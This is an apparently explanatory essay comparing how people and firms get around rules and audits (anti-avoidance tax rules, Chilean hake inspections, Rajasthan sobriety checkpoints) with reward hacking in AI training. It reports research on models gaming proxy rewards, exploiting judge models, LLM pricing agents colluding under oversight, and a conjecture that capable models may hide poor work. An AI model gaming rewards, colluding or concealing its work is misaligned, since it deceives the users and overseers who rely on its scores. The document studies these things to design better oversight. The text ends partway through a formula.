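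Suppose a user wants a program to pass its tests and be easy to maintain, and values both equally, with a weight w of 1 each. The model has ten hours to divide between them, and each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less. The best split is five hours each, for a total value of 2√5, or about 4.47.

The evaluator, however, measures only the tests, with a reward weight r of 1. Wang and Huang use λ for the extent to which the score drives the model's behaviour, while the remainder, 1 − λ, follows the user's true goal. The model then acts as if the two qualities had these weights:

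passing tests: λr + (1 − λ)w

maintainability: (1 − λ)w

With λ at one half, the weights are 1 and 0.5. Under the square-root assumption, hours divide in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the split is eight hours to two.

| λ | Hours on passing tests | Hours on maintainability | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |

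In the middle row, the measured quality is 26% higher than under the best split, so an evaluator who looks only at the tests sees an improvement while the user is worse off. Increasing the reward for the tests harms the user further. If r doubles to 2, the split becomes nine hours to one and the value falls to 4.00.

Wang and Huang prove the general version. If the evaluator leaves out at least one quality and the score has any influence, the result is worse than the best use of the same effort. The unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they should. The theory holds total effort fixed, so it leaves out the possible benefit of rewards leading people to work harder or a model to become more capable.

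They also propose a distortion index, the ratio of a quality's weight in the model's behaviour to its true weight, to predict which qualities a model will neglect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, already computes a version of it. But the index can predict too little effort where the model spends too much. One of their corollaries is that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. But if r is 0.8 in the example, the model spends 7.6 hours on the tests, more than the ideal five, because maintainability has lost even more weight.

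A second proof concerns models that use tools. If every pair of tools interacts in a way that needs its own check, ten tools involve at least 55 separate qualities to check, and 100 tools involve at least 5,050. An overseer who can run three checks per tool covers up to 55% of the qualities with ten tools and up to 6% with 100. Coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

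Wang and Huang's proof does not establish their further claim that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit. In the square-root example with λ at one half, the user loses 5.1% of the possible value when the evaluator measures half of many equally important qualities, but 0.5% when it measures one in a hundred. When so few qualities are measured, they cannot draw much effort away from the rest. Falling coverage is a reason to worry about what evaluators miss, but the size of the harm depends on how strongly the score drives behaviour and on what it rewards.

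They present their claims about more capable models as conjectures. They suggest that beyond some level of capability, a model gains more by making its work hard to assess than by doing it better. Arbitrage would then be closer to concealment, and a more capable model could leave its user worse off. They give a partial argument that such a threshold exists, but they have not verified a condition that a full proof would need, and they report no experiments.

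An earlier paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), proved that if a learner can adopt any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy reward is safe from hacking only if it or the true reward is constant. A constant reward gives the learner no reason to prefer one policy to another. When the learner can choose only from a finite set of policies, useful proxies that cannot be hacked do exist. Whether a fixed rule holds therefore depends on what the learner can do as well as on how the rule is worded.

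### Pricing agents under visible oversight

Some AI systems can adapt to an overseer without further training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing sellers. The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. They saw each other's past prices and their own sales and profits, and kept notes from one period to the next, but could not send messages. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, was about 1.47. A monopolist would charge about 1.93. With one version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive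 price, compared with 29% for a version that pointed out the benefits of undercutting.

*Oversight is Not Compliance*, a paper by Anto and Vazquez for a workshop at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, added an overseer to a market of this kind. The overseer either logged what the agents did, made them revise a price once, or vetoed prices. The best choice depended on the model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive level, while revision moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 past it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive level under all three.

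The agents seem, from their notes, to have interpreted the overseer differently. GPT-5.4 mini treated the price cap as a hard limit and stayed just under it, much like the Spanish firms that bunched below €6 million in revenue. DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated it as a target to exceed, and Claude Sonnet 4 as something it had discovered about the market. Anto and Vazquez found that neither the notes nor the agents' public justifications reliably showed how an agent had interpreted the overseer. A structured disclosure flag was clearer, but it wasn't reliable either.

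Firms also differ in how they respond to a rule, but the reasons are often visible, such as the cost of a loophole or the paper trail a sale leaves. No comparable reasons are known for the differences among these three models, and their ranking may not hold elsewhere. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that the same model can price competitively in one deployment and above the competitive level in another. High prices also do not prove that the agents are sustaining a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how sellers would punish a rival for cutting its price, which cannot be determined from prices alone.

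Changing what the agents earn may work better than telling them what to do. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not eliminate overcharging. Deducting expected damages from profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that priced at random lowered them further. Garra tested only one model, so it is unclear whether the same remedies would work on the three that Anto and Vazquez tested.

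The agents' parameters never changed during these pricing experiments, so none of the results shows learning through training on reward. The agents did respond to the profits and prices they were given, but they may also have drawn on text from their earlier training. Fish and colleagues think public documents on antitrust, including research papers and case files, could plausibly influence how such agents set prices.

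Competition authorities face similar uncertainty about people. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, note that nobody can verify whether executives coordinate by strategic reasoning or by habits learned from experience, so enforcement targets their conduct. Targeting conduct may be enough for a price regulator. A developer has more reason to care where a behaviour came from, because correcting the reward removes the training pressure to use a loophole but may not remove what the model has learned about it.

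## Can rules be written or revised so that they are harder to get around?

Lawmakers who find a loophole usually keep the rule public and change its form. They can add a broad principle meant to cover schemes nobody has thought of yet. Tax law has used this approach the longest, and AI developers do something similar when they have one model grade another's work against a written principle.

### Rules and standards

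Lawyers call a speed limit of 55 miles an hour a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, with lawmakers deciding what a rule requires before people act and courts deciding what a standard requires afterwards. Either kind of law can be simple or detailed.

The timing affects who pays to work out what the law should require. Lawmakers do this work once when they write a rule, but under a standard each person has to predict what a court would decide, often with a lawyer's help, and the court may then have to decide it. Suppose writing a good rule costs $1 million and applying a standard costs $20,000 per case. The rule is cheaper if the situation arises more than 50 times. On Kaplow's analysis, rules are therefore better suited to common conduct and standards to rare conduct.

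A drafter might reasonably ignore conduct that is rare, but an adaptive learner can make it common. For example, an owner could avoid a tax on the profit from selling a building by granting a 99-year lease with all the rent paid up front. Hardly anyone would do this without the tax, but the tax gives every seller a reason to try it.

The legal scholar David Weisbach argues for anti-abuse rules in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). If tax law consists only of rules, drafters have to cover every odd transaction that taxpayers might switch to, which makes the law very complicated. An anti-abuse rule is a standard, added to the ordinary rules, that lets the authorities deny the benefits of regulatory arbitrage. Drafters can then write simple rules for ordinary sales and leave unusual substitutes, such as a 99-year lease, to the standard.

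### How anti-avoidance rules have worked

Many countries now have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority deny the tax benefit of almost any transaction it considers abusive. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, compared firms across countries before and after governments enacted or strengthened such rules. Firms avoided significantly less tax afterwards. The drop was largest among firms that had avoided the most, and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof.

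*The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor) found less avoidance among 517 Chinese firms after China introduced its rule in January 2008. This is weaker evidence because China tightened and consolidated its tax law at the same time.

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule in its tax law since 1988. According to the government's 2022 consultation paper, *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, the tax agency had considered the rule in about 1,600 cases by March 2021 and applied it in over 1,300, though in half of those only as a fallback argument. In the fiscal years 2016 to 2021, the agency used the rule to assess $4.1 billion in tax, some of which it will never collect. The paper adds that many aggressive tax schemes never go ahead because the rule would probably apply to them.

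One of the rule's original aims was to end the cycle of new tax measures and new schemes, which Kane calls the regulatory dialectic. The Government of Canada concedes that the rule did not end this cycle. That is compatible with Cowx and Kerr's result, since a standard can reduce avoidance while the cycle continues.

The usual objection to standards is that they are uncertain and depend on the judge. In *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, Jonathan Choi (2019) describes how American anti-abuse doctrines required judges to weigh the facts of a case and ignore the tax statute at issue. Some judges considered the statute anyway, which led to inconsistent decisions.

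Canadian courts had trouble with the anti-avoidance rule's requirement that a transaction be mainly about tax. In a case involving Loblaw Financial, which the court decided on other grounds, the judge found that the company had misused an exemption meant for banks. He still thought the rule would not apply, because the company's main purpose was to make money from investments in a low-tax country, though he called it "a close call". Courts have given this kind of reason in about 29% of their refusals to apply the rule since its first Supreme Court case.

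Taxpayers can also learn from the decisions. Canadian Pacific borrowed in Australian dollars to get a tax benefit, but the court held that the loan's main purpose was to raise capital, so the anti-avoidance rule did not apply. It might have applied if the company had already borrowed the money and then restructured the loan to get the same benefit. An adviser who reads that judgment learns to build the tax saving into a deal with another purpose. Each decision makes the standard more predictable for honest taxpayers, but also shows others how to avoid tax without breaching it. Canada revised the test in June 2024. According to the law-firm site TaxPage (2025), it now covers transactions in which avoiding tax is only one of the main purposes.

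Vague wording can even help the avoider when it defines an exemption. Many European countries tax a parent company on some of the profits of its subsidiaries in low-tax countries. In 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled that, within the European Economic Area, countries could apply this tax only to wholly artificial arrangements, so subsidiaries there with enough "substance" became exempt. The law describes substance loosely, in terms such as staff, equipment and premises.

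Gschossmann and Pfrang (2026), in *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?*, found that the affected companies then raised the low-tax share of their new subsidiaries by 28%. Some increase was likely under any exemption, however precise, so their second test is more informative. After a 2016 directive made other European countries adopt the same kind of tax and exemption, newly affected subsidiaries in low-tax countries spent more on staff but did not invest more. Staff costs and employment fell at sister companies in high-tax countries. The companies seem to have qualified for the exemption by moving staff, or at least reported staff costs, because that was cheaper than moving factories.

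### When the judge is an AI model

Developers can train models with standards too. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a judge model compares two answers against a written principle and picks the one that fits better. These choices are used to train another model, whose scores serve as the reward. A principle such as "prefer code that solves the general problem" could catch the stored answers in the earlier programming example even if nobody had foreseen them. Kaplow's cost argument is also weaker here, since a judge model can grade a million answers quickly and cheaply.

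However good the principle is, the policy learns from the judge's scores. A judge with fixed parameters scores similar answers in much the same way each time. It is in effect a fixed rule, and the policy can learn where its scores depart from the principle.

Some gap between an answer's score and its true quality is almost unavoidable. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. A developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, half of that answer's lead in score over a typical answer comes from quality and half from error. If the errors consistently favour some feature, such as confident language, training on the scores will make that feature more common.

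A tax court is harder to exploit in this way because it may take years to rule on a scheme, it hears an opposing argument, and a taxpayer can't submit a thousand slightly different versions to see which does best. A model in training does roughly that, and gets a score for each version.

Uncertainty probably also deters people more than it deters models. A company that dislikes risk may drop a scheme because it can't tell how a judge would rule. Policy-gradient training responds to average reward, so an erratic grader discourages a behaviour no more than a predictable grader that gives it the same average score.

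### Passing by mixing

Some requirements are hard to enforce because of their structure, however carefully the regulator words them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that cannot see inside a company's AI models and can only test the service it sells. Suppose the regulator requires accuracy above 70% for each of two groups of customers, and the company has two models that both fail. To try to pass, the company tosses a coin for each customer to decide which model answers.

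| Service | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 60% | Fails |
| Model 2 | 60% | 90% | Fails |
| Coin toss between them | 75% | 75% | Passes |

Whether this counts as arbitrage depends on the requirement's purpose. The mixed service is 75% accurate for both groups. But if the regulator wanted companies to build models that work for everyone, the coin toss defeats that purpose, because half the customers in each group get a model that serves their group badly.

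The regulator might try to solve the problem with financial incentives. In the scheme that Singh and colleagues study, a company pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the company may charge, depending on its test results. Ideally, every compliant company, and no other, would find a licence that more than covers the fee.

In the example, the regulator can't design licences that admit the mixed service and keep out both failing models. Suppose the fee is $10 million and the mixed service would earn $12 million on average under some licence. Half of its results come from each model, so its expected income is the average of what the two models would earn alone. At least one of them must therefore earn $12 million or more, and a company selling only that failing model would enter the market too. If the regulator makes the licences strict enough to keep out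 both models, it also keeps out the mixed service, even though that service meets the requirement.

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu of licences can perfectly separate compliant from non-compliant companies if and only if the set of non-compliant results is convex and closed. Convex means that any mixture of non-compliant results is also non-compliant. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, so a model exactly on the threshold fails. Requiring overall accuracy above 75% meets both conditions, because no mixture of models at or below 75% can exceed 75%. A checklist usually doesn't, because models that fail different items can pass when mixed.

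The regulator can always make the forbidden set convex by also forbidding the mixtures, but that may exclude good models. In the example, a model with 100% accuracy for group A and exactly 70% for group B fails, and so does a model with those figures reversed. Any mixture of the two averages 85% across the groups. To forbid every mixture of failing models, the regulator has to reject any service whose two accuracy figures average 85% or less. That rule excludes a model with 80% accuracy for both groups, which comfortably passes the original test.

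Singh and colleagues also suggest using a weighted average of the groups' accuracy instead of a separate threshold for each group. That makes the forbidden set convex, but it lets a company offset low accuracy for one group with high accuracy for the other. With equal weights and a threshold of 75%, a model with 100% accuracy for group A and 55% for group B would pass.

The mixing problem appeared in a simulation in which the regulator banned three patterns of test results. A company drew on all three at random in equal shares. When the regulator compared the company's results with each banned pattern separately, the company got its licence because the mixture differed from all three. When the regulator also banned mixtures, the company stayed out.

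The theorem assumes that companies know how their models perform and enter the market only if they expect to profit. It also assumes that the tests capture ordinary behaviour, so a convex requirement offers no protection against a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

The same reasoning about averages applies to AI training. A policy that chooses at random between two behaviours earns the average of their rewards, so a developer who scores each answer separately cannot reward the mixture more than the higher-scoring behaviour. The risk comes later, if the developer uses a checklist to decide whether to release the finished model.

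### When monitoring improves and the firm redesigns

A regulator can also keep the requirement and get better at detecting violations. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can profit from harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and punishes the conduct, the firm can stop or pay to modify the violation, and the regulator then has to detect the new version.

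When the sanction is capped, the model has three possible outcomes: the firm complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely. AI monitoring can move the firm from endless redesign to stopping once caught, but only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why there is a threshold. Let d be the chance that the regulator catches a violation in any month, so that a violation lasts 1/d months on average. Measure money in months of profit from the conduct, with a fine F of 2 and a redesign cost K of 3. After the regulator catches it, the firm gains from redesigning if

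1/d > F + K,

which here means a detection chance below 20%. The first version needs no redesign, so starting pays if 1/d > F, or below 50%. With 100 such firms, the first year looks like this:

| Monthly chance of detection | What firms do | Months of harm, all firms | Cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Redesign every time | 1,200 | 60 |
| 15% | Redesign every time | 1,200 | 180 |
| 25% | Stop once caught | 387 | 97 |
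| 60% | Never start | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the second, the regulator triples its detection rate and its caseload, but harm does not fall. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. A regulator that measured its success by the number of cases would wrongly consider the second row the best result in the table.

If the firm can also use AI, redesigning becomes cheaper and the regulator needs a higher chance of detection. In the example, cutting the redesign cost from 3 to 1 raises the necessary chance from 20% to 33%, so a regulator that had reached 25% would again face redesigned violations.

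Congestion is worse when people have to review what the AI flags. Suppose the system catches 25% of violations, which is 25 cases in the first month, and staff can review 25 cases a month. That would be enough if every flag were correct. But if the system also checks 1,000 honest firms and wrongly flags 2% of them, it adds 20 false alarms. Staff who pick cases at random then reach only about 14 of the real violations, so the effective detection chance is 14% and the firms keep redesigning. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.5% raises that chance to about 21%, just over the threshold, without any improvement in detection. Jin and colleagues conclude more generally that precision matters as much as detection when review capacity is the limit.

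The model is theoretical, and real regulators rarely know what a redesign costs. Still, the model gives reason to be sceptical of a pilot programme that produces many cases, and of one that seems to fail. A small increase in monitoring might have no effect on harm even if a larger one would work well.

### When revision converges

Whether revision ends the cycle depends mainly on the cost of the learner's next workaround and how much it earns. In the example, a firm with a 10% chance of being detected keeps redesigning as long as F + K is below 10. If the easy variations run out and the next one would cost nine months of profit, the firm gives up even though monitoring has not improved. Falling profits have the same effect. Scores in the experiment by Liu and colleagues declined under repeated patching, which fits this pattern.

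Revising a rule just moves the gap if the next version of the scheme is as cheap and profitable as the last. If a rule banned 99-year leases, for example, owners could still grant 98-year leases. A good standard helps because it may already cover the next version. If it does, the taxpayer has to change the scheme more, which usually costs more.

A model in training is a difficult case because it produces varied answers anyway, so trying a variation takes almost no extra effort. If K is zero in the example, the threshold for stopping rises to 50%, the same as the threshold for never starting, so there is no middle range in which the learner stops after the regulator catches it. A developer can't rely on the effort of trying another variation to deter such a learner, and has to catch more violations or penalise them more heavily.

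## When do random audits deter people and firms that learn?

An overseer who needs to catch more violations can inspect more often or make the same number of inspections harder to predict. Researchers tested both options on fish vendors in Chile and drunk drivers in India, who had weeks to adjust. Unpredictable inspections worked better in both countries. More frequent inspections helped in India when the checkpoints moved around, but in Chile they may have backfired, apparently because vendors learned from each visit how to get through the next one.

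### The inspection game

Economists use a model called the inspection game to explain why an inspector should be unpredictable. Suppose that each morning a vendor decides whether to sell illegal fish and an inspector decides whether to visit, neither knowing the other's choice. Selling earns the vendor $100 and the fine is $400, so a vendor caught selling ends up $300 worse off. A visit costs the inspector $20. An illegal sale does $100 of harm unless the inspector is there to stop it.

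| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor sells | Vendor −$300, inspector −$20 | Vendor +$100, inspector −$100 |
| Vendor complies | Vendor $0, inspector −$20 | Vendor $0, inspector $0 |

Neither the inspector nor the vendor can settle into a habit, because the other could exploit it. If the inspector always visits, the vendor complies and the visits waste money. If the inspector then stops visiting, the vendor starts selling again.

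The solution is for each to act at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If the inspector visits with probability p, selling earns the vendor on average

100(1 − p) − 300p = 100 − 400p,

which is zero when p is one quarter. If the vendor sells with probability q, staying away costs the inspector 100q on average. That equals the $20 cost of a visit when q is one fifth. In equilibrium, then, the inspector visits one day in four and the vendor sells one day in five.

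An inspector who came exactly every fourth day would do the same amount of work, but the vendor would sell on the other three days and earn $300. With a random draw, every day carries the same risk and selling earns nothing on average.

If the fine rises to $1,000, the inspector cuts visits to one day in ten at equilibrium, but the vendor still sells one day in five because q depends only on the inspector's costs. This result doesn't arise in Becker's theory, which assumes that the authorities set the chance of conviction.

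An inspector who can make a binding promise does much better. If the inspector announces a visit rate slightly above one in four and uses a random number generator to pick the days, selling loses money, so the vendor stops. The inspector then spends a little over $5 a day, whereas visits and harm together cost $20 a day in the equilibrium without a promise. The promise is hard to keep because every visit to a compliant vendor looks like a waste of $20.

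This reasoning assumes the vendor knows the visit rate. Real vendors have to estimate it from experience, and they may learn other things in the process.

### Illegal fish in Chile

The Chilean hake trial took place during the September ban in 2015. Fish vendors there move between outdoor markets in groups called circuits. A circuit might sell in one neighbourhood on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to receive inspections. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

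In 39 of the inspected circuits, inspectors were to follow a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9am. In the other 44, the days changed from week to week. The researchers also varied how often inspectors visited, with one visit a week in 49 circuits and more than one, usually two, in 34.

Separately, the fisheries agency asked consumers to respect the ban. It mailed letters to about 20,000 addresses, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters. Some circuits had both this campaign and inspections, and nine had neither.

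The 29 mystery shoppers were mostly women in their forties, like the typical customer. They made about 900 visits without knowing which markets the inspectors were targeting, and asked for hake even when none was on display. The inspectors' records would have been a poor substitute, because the inspectors reported illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found.

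Hake became scarcer during September even where nobody inspected, so the results below are reductions beyond that decline. They cover all hake, including fish that vendors hid or claimed to have frozen in August.

| Approach | Extra fall in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable inspections | 19 | $4.51 |
| Predictable inspections | 6 | $13.11 |
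| Once a week | 16 | $4.13 |
| More than once a week | 7 | $17.79 |
| Information campaign alone | 13 | $4.98 |

The evidence that predictability matters is fairly strong. If the schedules worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the one between 19 and 6 points would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The effect of predictable visits was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Circuits with unpredictable schedules received slightly more visits, about 2.7 on average compared with 2.4, which may explain a little of the difference.

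The evidence on frequency is much weaker, since a gap of that size would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The cost figures use these estimates without accounting for their uncertainty, so the $17.79 is just as uncertain.

Inspections cut the share of stalls openly displaying fresh hake by about 18 percentage points, but cut the share selling hake in any form by only 13, and that smaller effect could be chance. The information campaign reduced both by about 13 points. Shoppers found no hidden or supposedly frozen hake in circuits that had only the campaign, presumably because vendors gain nothing by hiding fish from customers. Combining the two did not work noticeably better than either alone.

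The Chilean government chose to expand the information campaign. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think this was reasonable, even though infrequent, unpredictable inspections looked cheapest. In their view, vendors might find new ways around inspections, so the fisheries agency would have to keep revising them. The agency also made its inspections less predictable, according to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by the research network that supported the trial.

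### What each visit teaches

An inspection makes a vendor expect more inspections, which discourages selling. It also shows the vendor where inspectors look and which excuses they accept, which makes selling safer. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak built a model in which both kinds of learning happen at once.

Let V be the value of selling, F the fine and p the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit. Selling openly is worth V − pF on average. A vendor can instead spend c on hiding the fish, which defeats an inspection with probability g. Selling hidden fish is then worth

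V − pF(1 − g) − c.

The table continues the earlier example, with V at $100, F at $400 and a hiding cost of $20. The beliefs and success rates are invented.

| Visits so far | Expected chance of a visit (p) | Chance that hiding works (g) | Value of selling openly | Value of selling hidden fish | Vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | $60 | $40 | Sell openly |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | −$20 | −$16 | Stop |
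| 5 | 40% | 70% | −$60 | $32 | Sell hidden fish |

After two visits the policy looks like a success. After five, the vendor expects inspections more than ever but has gone back to selling.

The Chilean data partly fit this pattern. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits hid it or claimed it was frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all of them did. Stalls without freezers were, if anything, more likely than others to claim their hake was frozen. The shoppers found neither trick in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected circuit. About 4% of vendors in closer uninspected markets used these tricks, so some vendors probably learned from others' inspections.

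Vendors also learned when and where inspectors went. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake on the weekdays and in the markets that inspectors did not visit, much as American factories polluted more on days without monitoring. The evidence on vendors is only suggestive, because the inspectors chose which of a circuit's markets to visit.

The main evidence that frequent visits taught evasion is the timing. Circuits with frequent and infrequent visits had similar sales at first, but by the end of September vendors who had received frequent visits were selling more. In an earlier version of their paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak connect this to economist Deniz Okat's theory that people learn the weaknesses of an audit method by facing it repeatedly, so an auditor may deter more fraud by auditing less, even if audits cost nothing.

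That explanation is plausible, but the trial does not establish it. The researchers had not planned their tests of learning in advance, and the overall difference between frequent and infrequent visits may be due to chance. Extra visits also did not make vendors sell more on average. Sales fell as a market accumulated visits, though later visits reduced them less than the first few did.

### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

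Drunk drivers can learn less from checkpoints than fish vendors can from inspections. They can find out which road the police are on, but they can't move the alcohol they've drunk the way a vendor can move fish.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) reports a trial with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where officers had hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol. A pilot in 2010 covered 40 police stations, and the main phase in 2011 covered 183. Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, on the same day each week where possible. Others rotated checkpoints at random among all three places, and a comparison group held none. Checkpoints ran from 7pm to 10pm, one to three nights a week.

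Across all stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% during the campaign and the three months after it. At stations with rotating checkpoints, they fell by 29% and 30%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. (The paper's abstract gives the 17% and 25% for rotating checkpoints alone, but its detailed results show that they cover both kinds.) The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Daytime accidents rose at stations with rotating checkpoints, perhaps because some people started drinking earlier.

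The fixed checkpoints probably failed because many drunk drivers changed roads. These checkpoints stood at the best places, so they should have caught more drunk drivers than the rotating ones, but after the first two weeks they caught slightly fewer. The number caught per night also declined as the checks went on, which didn't happen at the rotating checkpoints. A police chief who looked only at arrests might have taken the decline as a sign that people had stopped driving drunk.

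At the end of the campaign, the police held one checkpoint at each station's second-ranked place. They caught far fewer drunk drivers there than at comparison stations, even where all the station's earlier checkpoints had been on the first road. Drivers who met the police on one main road apparently became wary of the other. Duflo and colleagues' estimates suggest they moved to the third road, where they expected no police.

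More checkpoints per week reduced night accidents further at rotating stations and made no difference at fixed ones. Frequent inspections seemed to have the opposite effect in Chile. A likely reason is that drivers mostly learned from extra checkpoints that the police could be anywhere, while vendors also learned from extra inspections how to pass them. But the two trials differ in many other ways, and neither measured the effect of frequency very precisely.

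### Who carries out the audit

After a random draw selects which vendor or road to check, someone still has to go there and report what they find. The Rajasthan police held only about 63% of the checkpoints the researchers had scheduled. In Chile, inspectors never reached almost a third of their assigned circuits.

Incentives for inspectors can help. In *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India*, Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) offered reserve officers the prospect of a transfer to a desirable police station if they ran sobriety checkpoints well. The offer greatly improved their performance.

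Officials can also adapt in ways that weaken enforcement. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite an Indian scheme that monitored nurses and penalized those who neglected their work. It worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect.

Conflicts of interest are worse when the audited firm hires the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a system that assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors then reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

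Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat served a different purpose from random inspection in the inspection game. The plants knew that an audit was coming, but could no longer choose a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one. Since the experiment changed assignment, pay and rechecking together, it can't show how much each contributed.

### When judgement beats a random draw

Inspectors often have a good idea of who is breaking the rules, and a purely random draw ignores that knowledge. Suppose ten of 100 factories are heavy polluters and a regulator can afford 20 inspections. A random draw reaches two of the ten on average. An official who knows the complaints and past readings might choose 20 factories that include eight of the ten.

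The same four economists found this kind of advantage in a second Gujarat experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The regulator added many inspections at randomly chosen plants, but compliance improved only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator targeted itself.

When officials use their judgement to choose which factories to inspect, factories that are never chosen learn that they are safe, and an official can take a bribe to leave one out. A regulator can reduce both problems by selecting factories at random, with a higher chance for suspicious factories and some chance for every factory.

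Spreading inspections evenly can also leave every place with too few. In the hake example, suppose vendors have learned to hide fish well enough to defeat 70% of inspections. Deterring them takes a visit on about two days in three. If an agency can make eight visits every ten days and splits them evenly between two markets, each market has a 40% chance of a visit on any given day, which deters nobody. Making all eight visits to one market would stop sales there but leave the other uninspected. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove more generally that, in the long run, random visits to both markets work best if the agency has enough capacity to deter vendors in both, and concentrating on one market works better if it has only enough for one.

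The best plan for the police depends on what drivers already believe. Duflo and colleagues estimated that drivers initially expected a crackdown to last about three days. They used their model of driver learning to search for better campaigns. The best single campaign lasted 82 days and put 35% of checkpoints on the most popular road, much like the actual rotation. But if campaigns became routine and drivers knew what to expect, the best one lasted 21 days and put 75% of checkpoints on that road. Drivers would already take the police seriously by then, so a show of force where most of them could see it would be enough.

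These figures come from simulations that rely on imprecise estimates of drivers' beliefs. They still suggest that rotation's advantage in Rajasthan came partly from the drivers' inexperience, and that the best pattern of checks may change as people get used to the checks.

### When more audits help

How much auditing an overseer needs depends heavily on how good people become at passing. In the hake example, a vendor who has learned the true visit rate stops selling when it rises above these levels:

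| Chance that hiding works (g) | Visit rate needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% |

Above 80%, even daily inspections fail to deter the vendor. Below that, extra visits help if they bring the rate over the threshold and don't teach the vendor to hide better. They do harm if each visit improves the vendor's hiding more than it increases the vendor's fear of being caught. This is most likely when inspectors use the same method every time and people can easily defeat it. Developers who audit a model in training face the same question about how often to audit.

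Improving inspections can therefore help more than repeating them. Chile's ban covered hake in any form, so inspectors could have fined vendors for frozen fish, but they were lenient towards vendors who said they had caught it in August. Rejecting that excuse would have made every visit more effective.

Better checks can also push cheating elsewhere. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite research by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal on Ecuador, where the tax authority obtained better information about firms' revenues. Once the authority had shown firms that it could verify their revenues, they raised their reported costs, which it couldn't verify, to match. Their total tax stayed the same.

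The trial in Chile was too short to show which visit frequency would work better in the long run, because the September ban ended while vendors were still changing their behavior. In the simulations by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, frequent visits work better at first, worse while vendors are learning to hide their fish, and better again once vendors have little left to learn.

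## What happens when random audits are built into training?

Developers can audit a model during training by sending a random share of its answers to a better but more expensive grader. Random audits of people, such as the Chilean fish vendors, work partly because people anticipate them. Policy-gradient training does not require the model to anticipate audits. Answers are selected for audit after the model has written them, and the selection affects what the model learns only through the scores, mainly through their average.

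### An audit changes the average reward

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested random audits whose effect on the average is easy to work out. Let P be an answer's proxy reward and G its gold reward. The researchers call the difference, P − G, the answer's rent, after the economists' term for income that someone gets by working the rules instead of producing anything of value. An answer that escapes the audit earns P. An audited answer earns G, minus a fine of F for each point of rent above a tolerance. If E is the rent above the tolerance and p is the audit probability, the average reward is

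(1 − p)P + pG − pFE.

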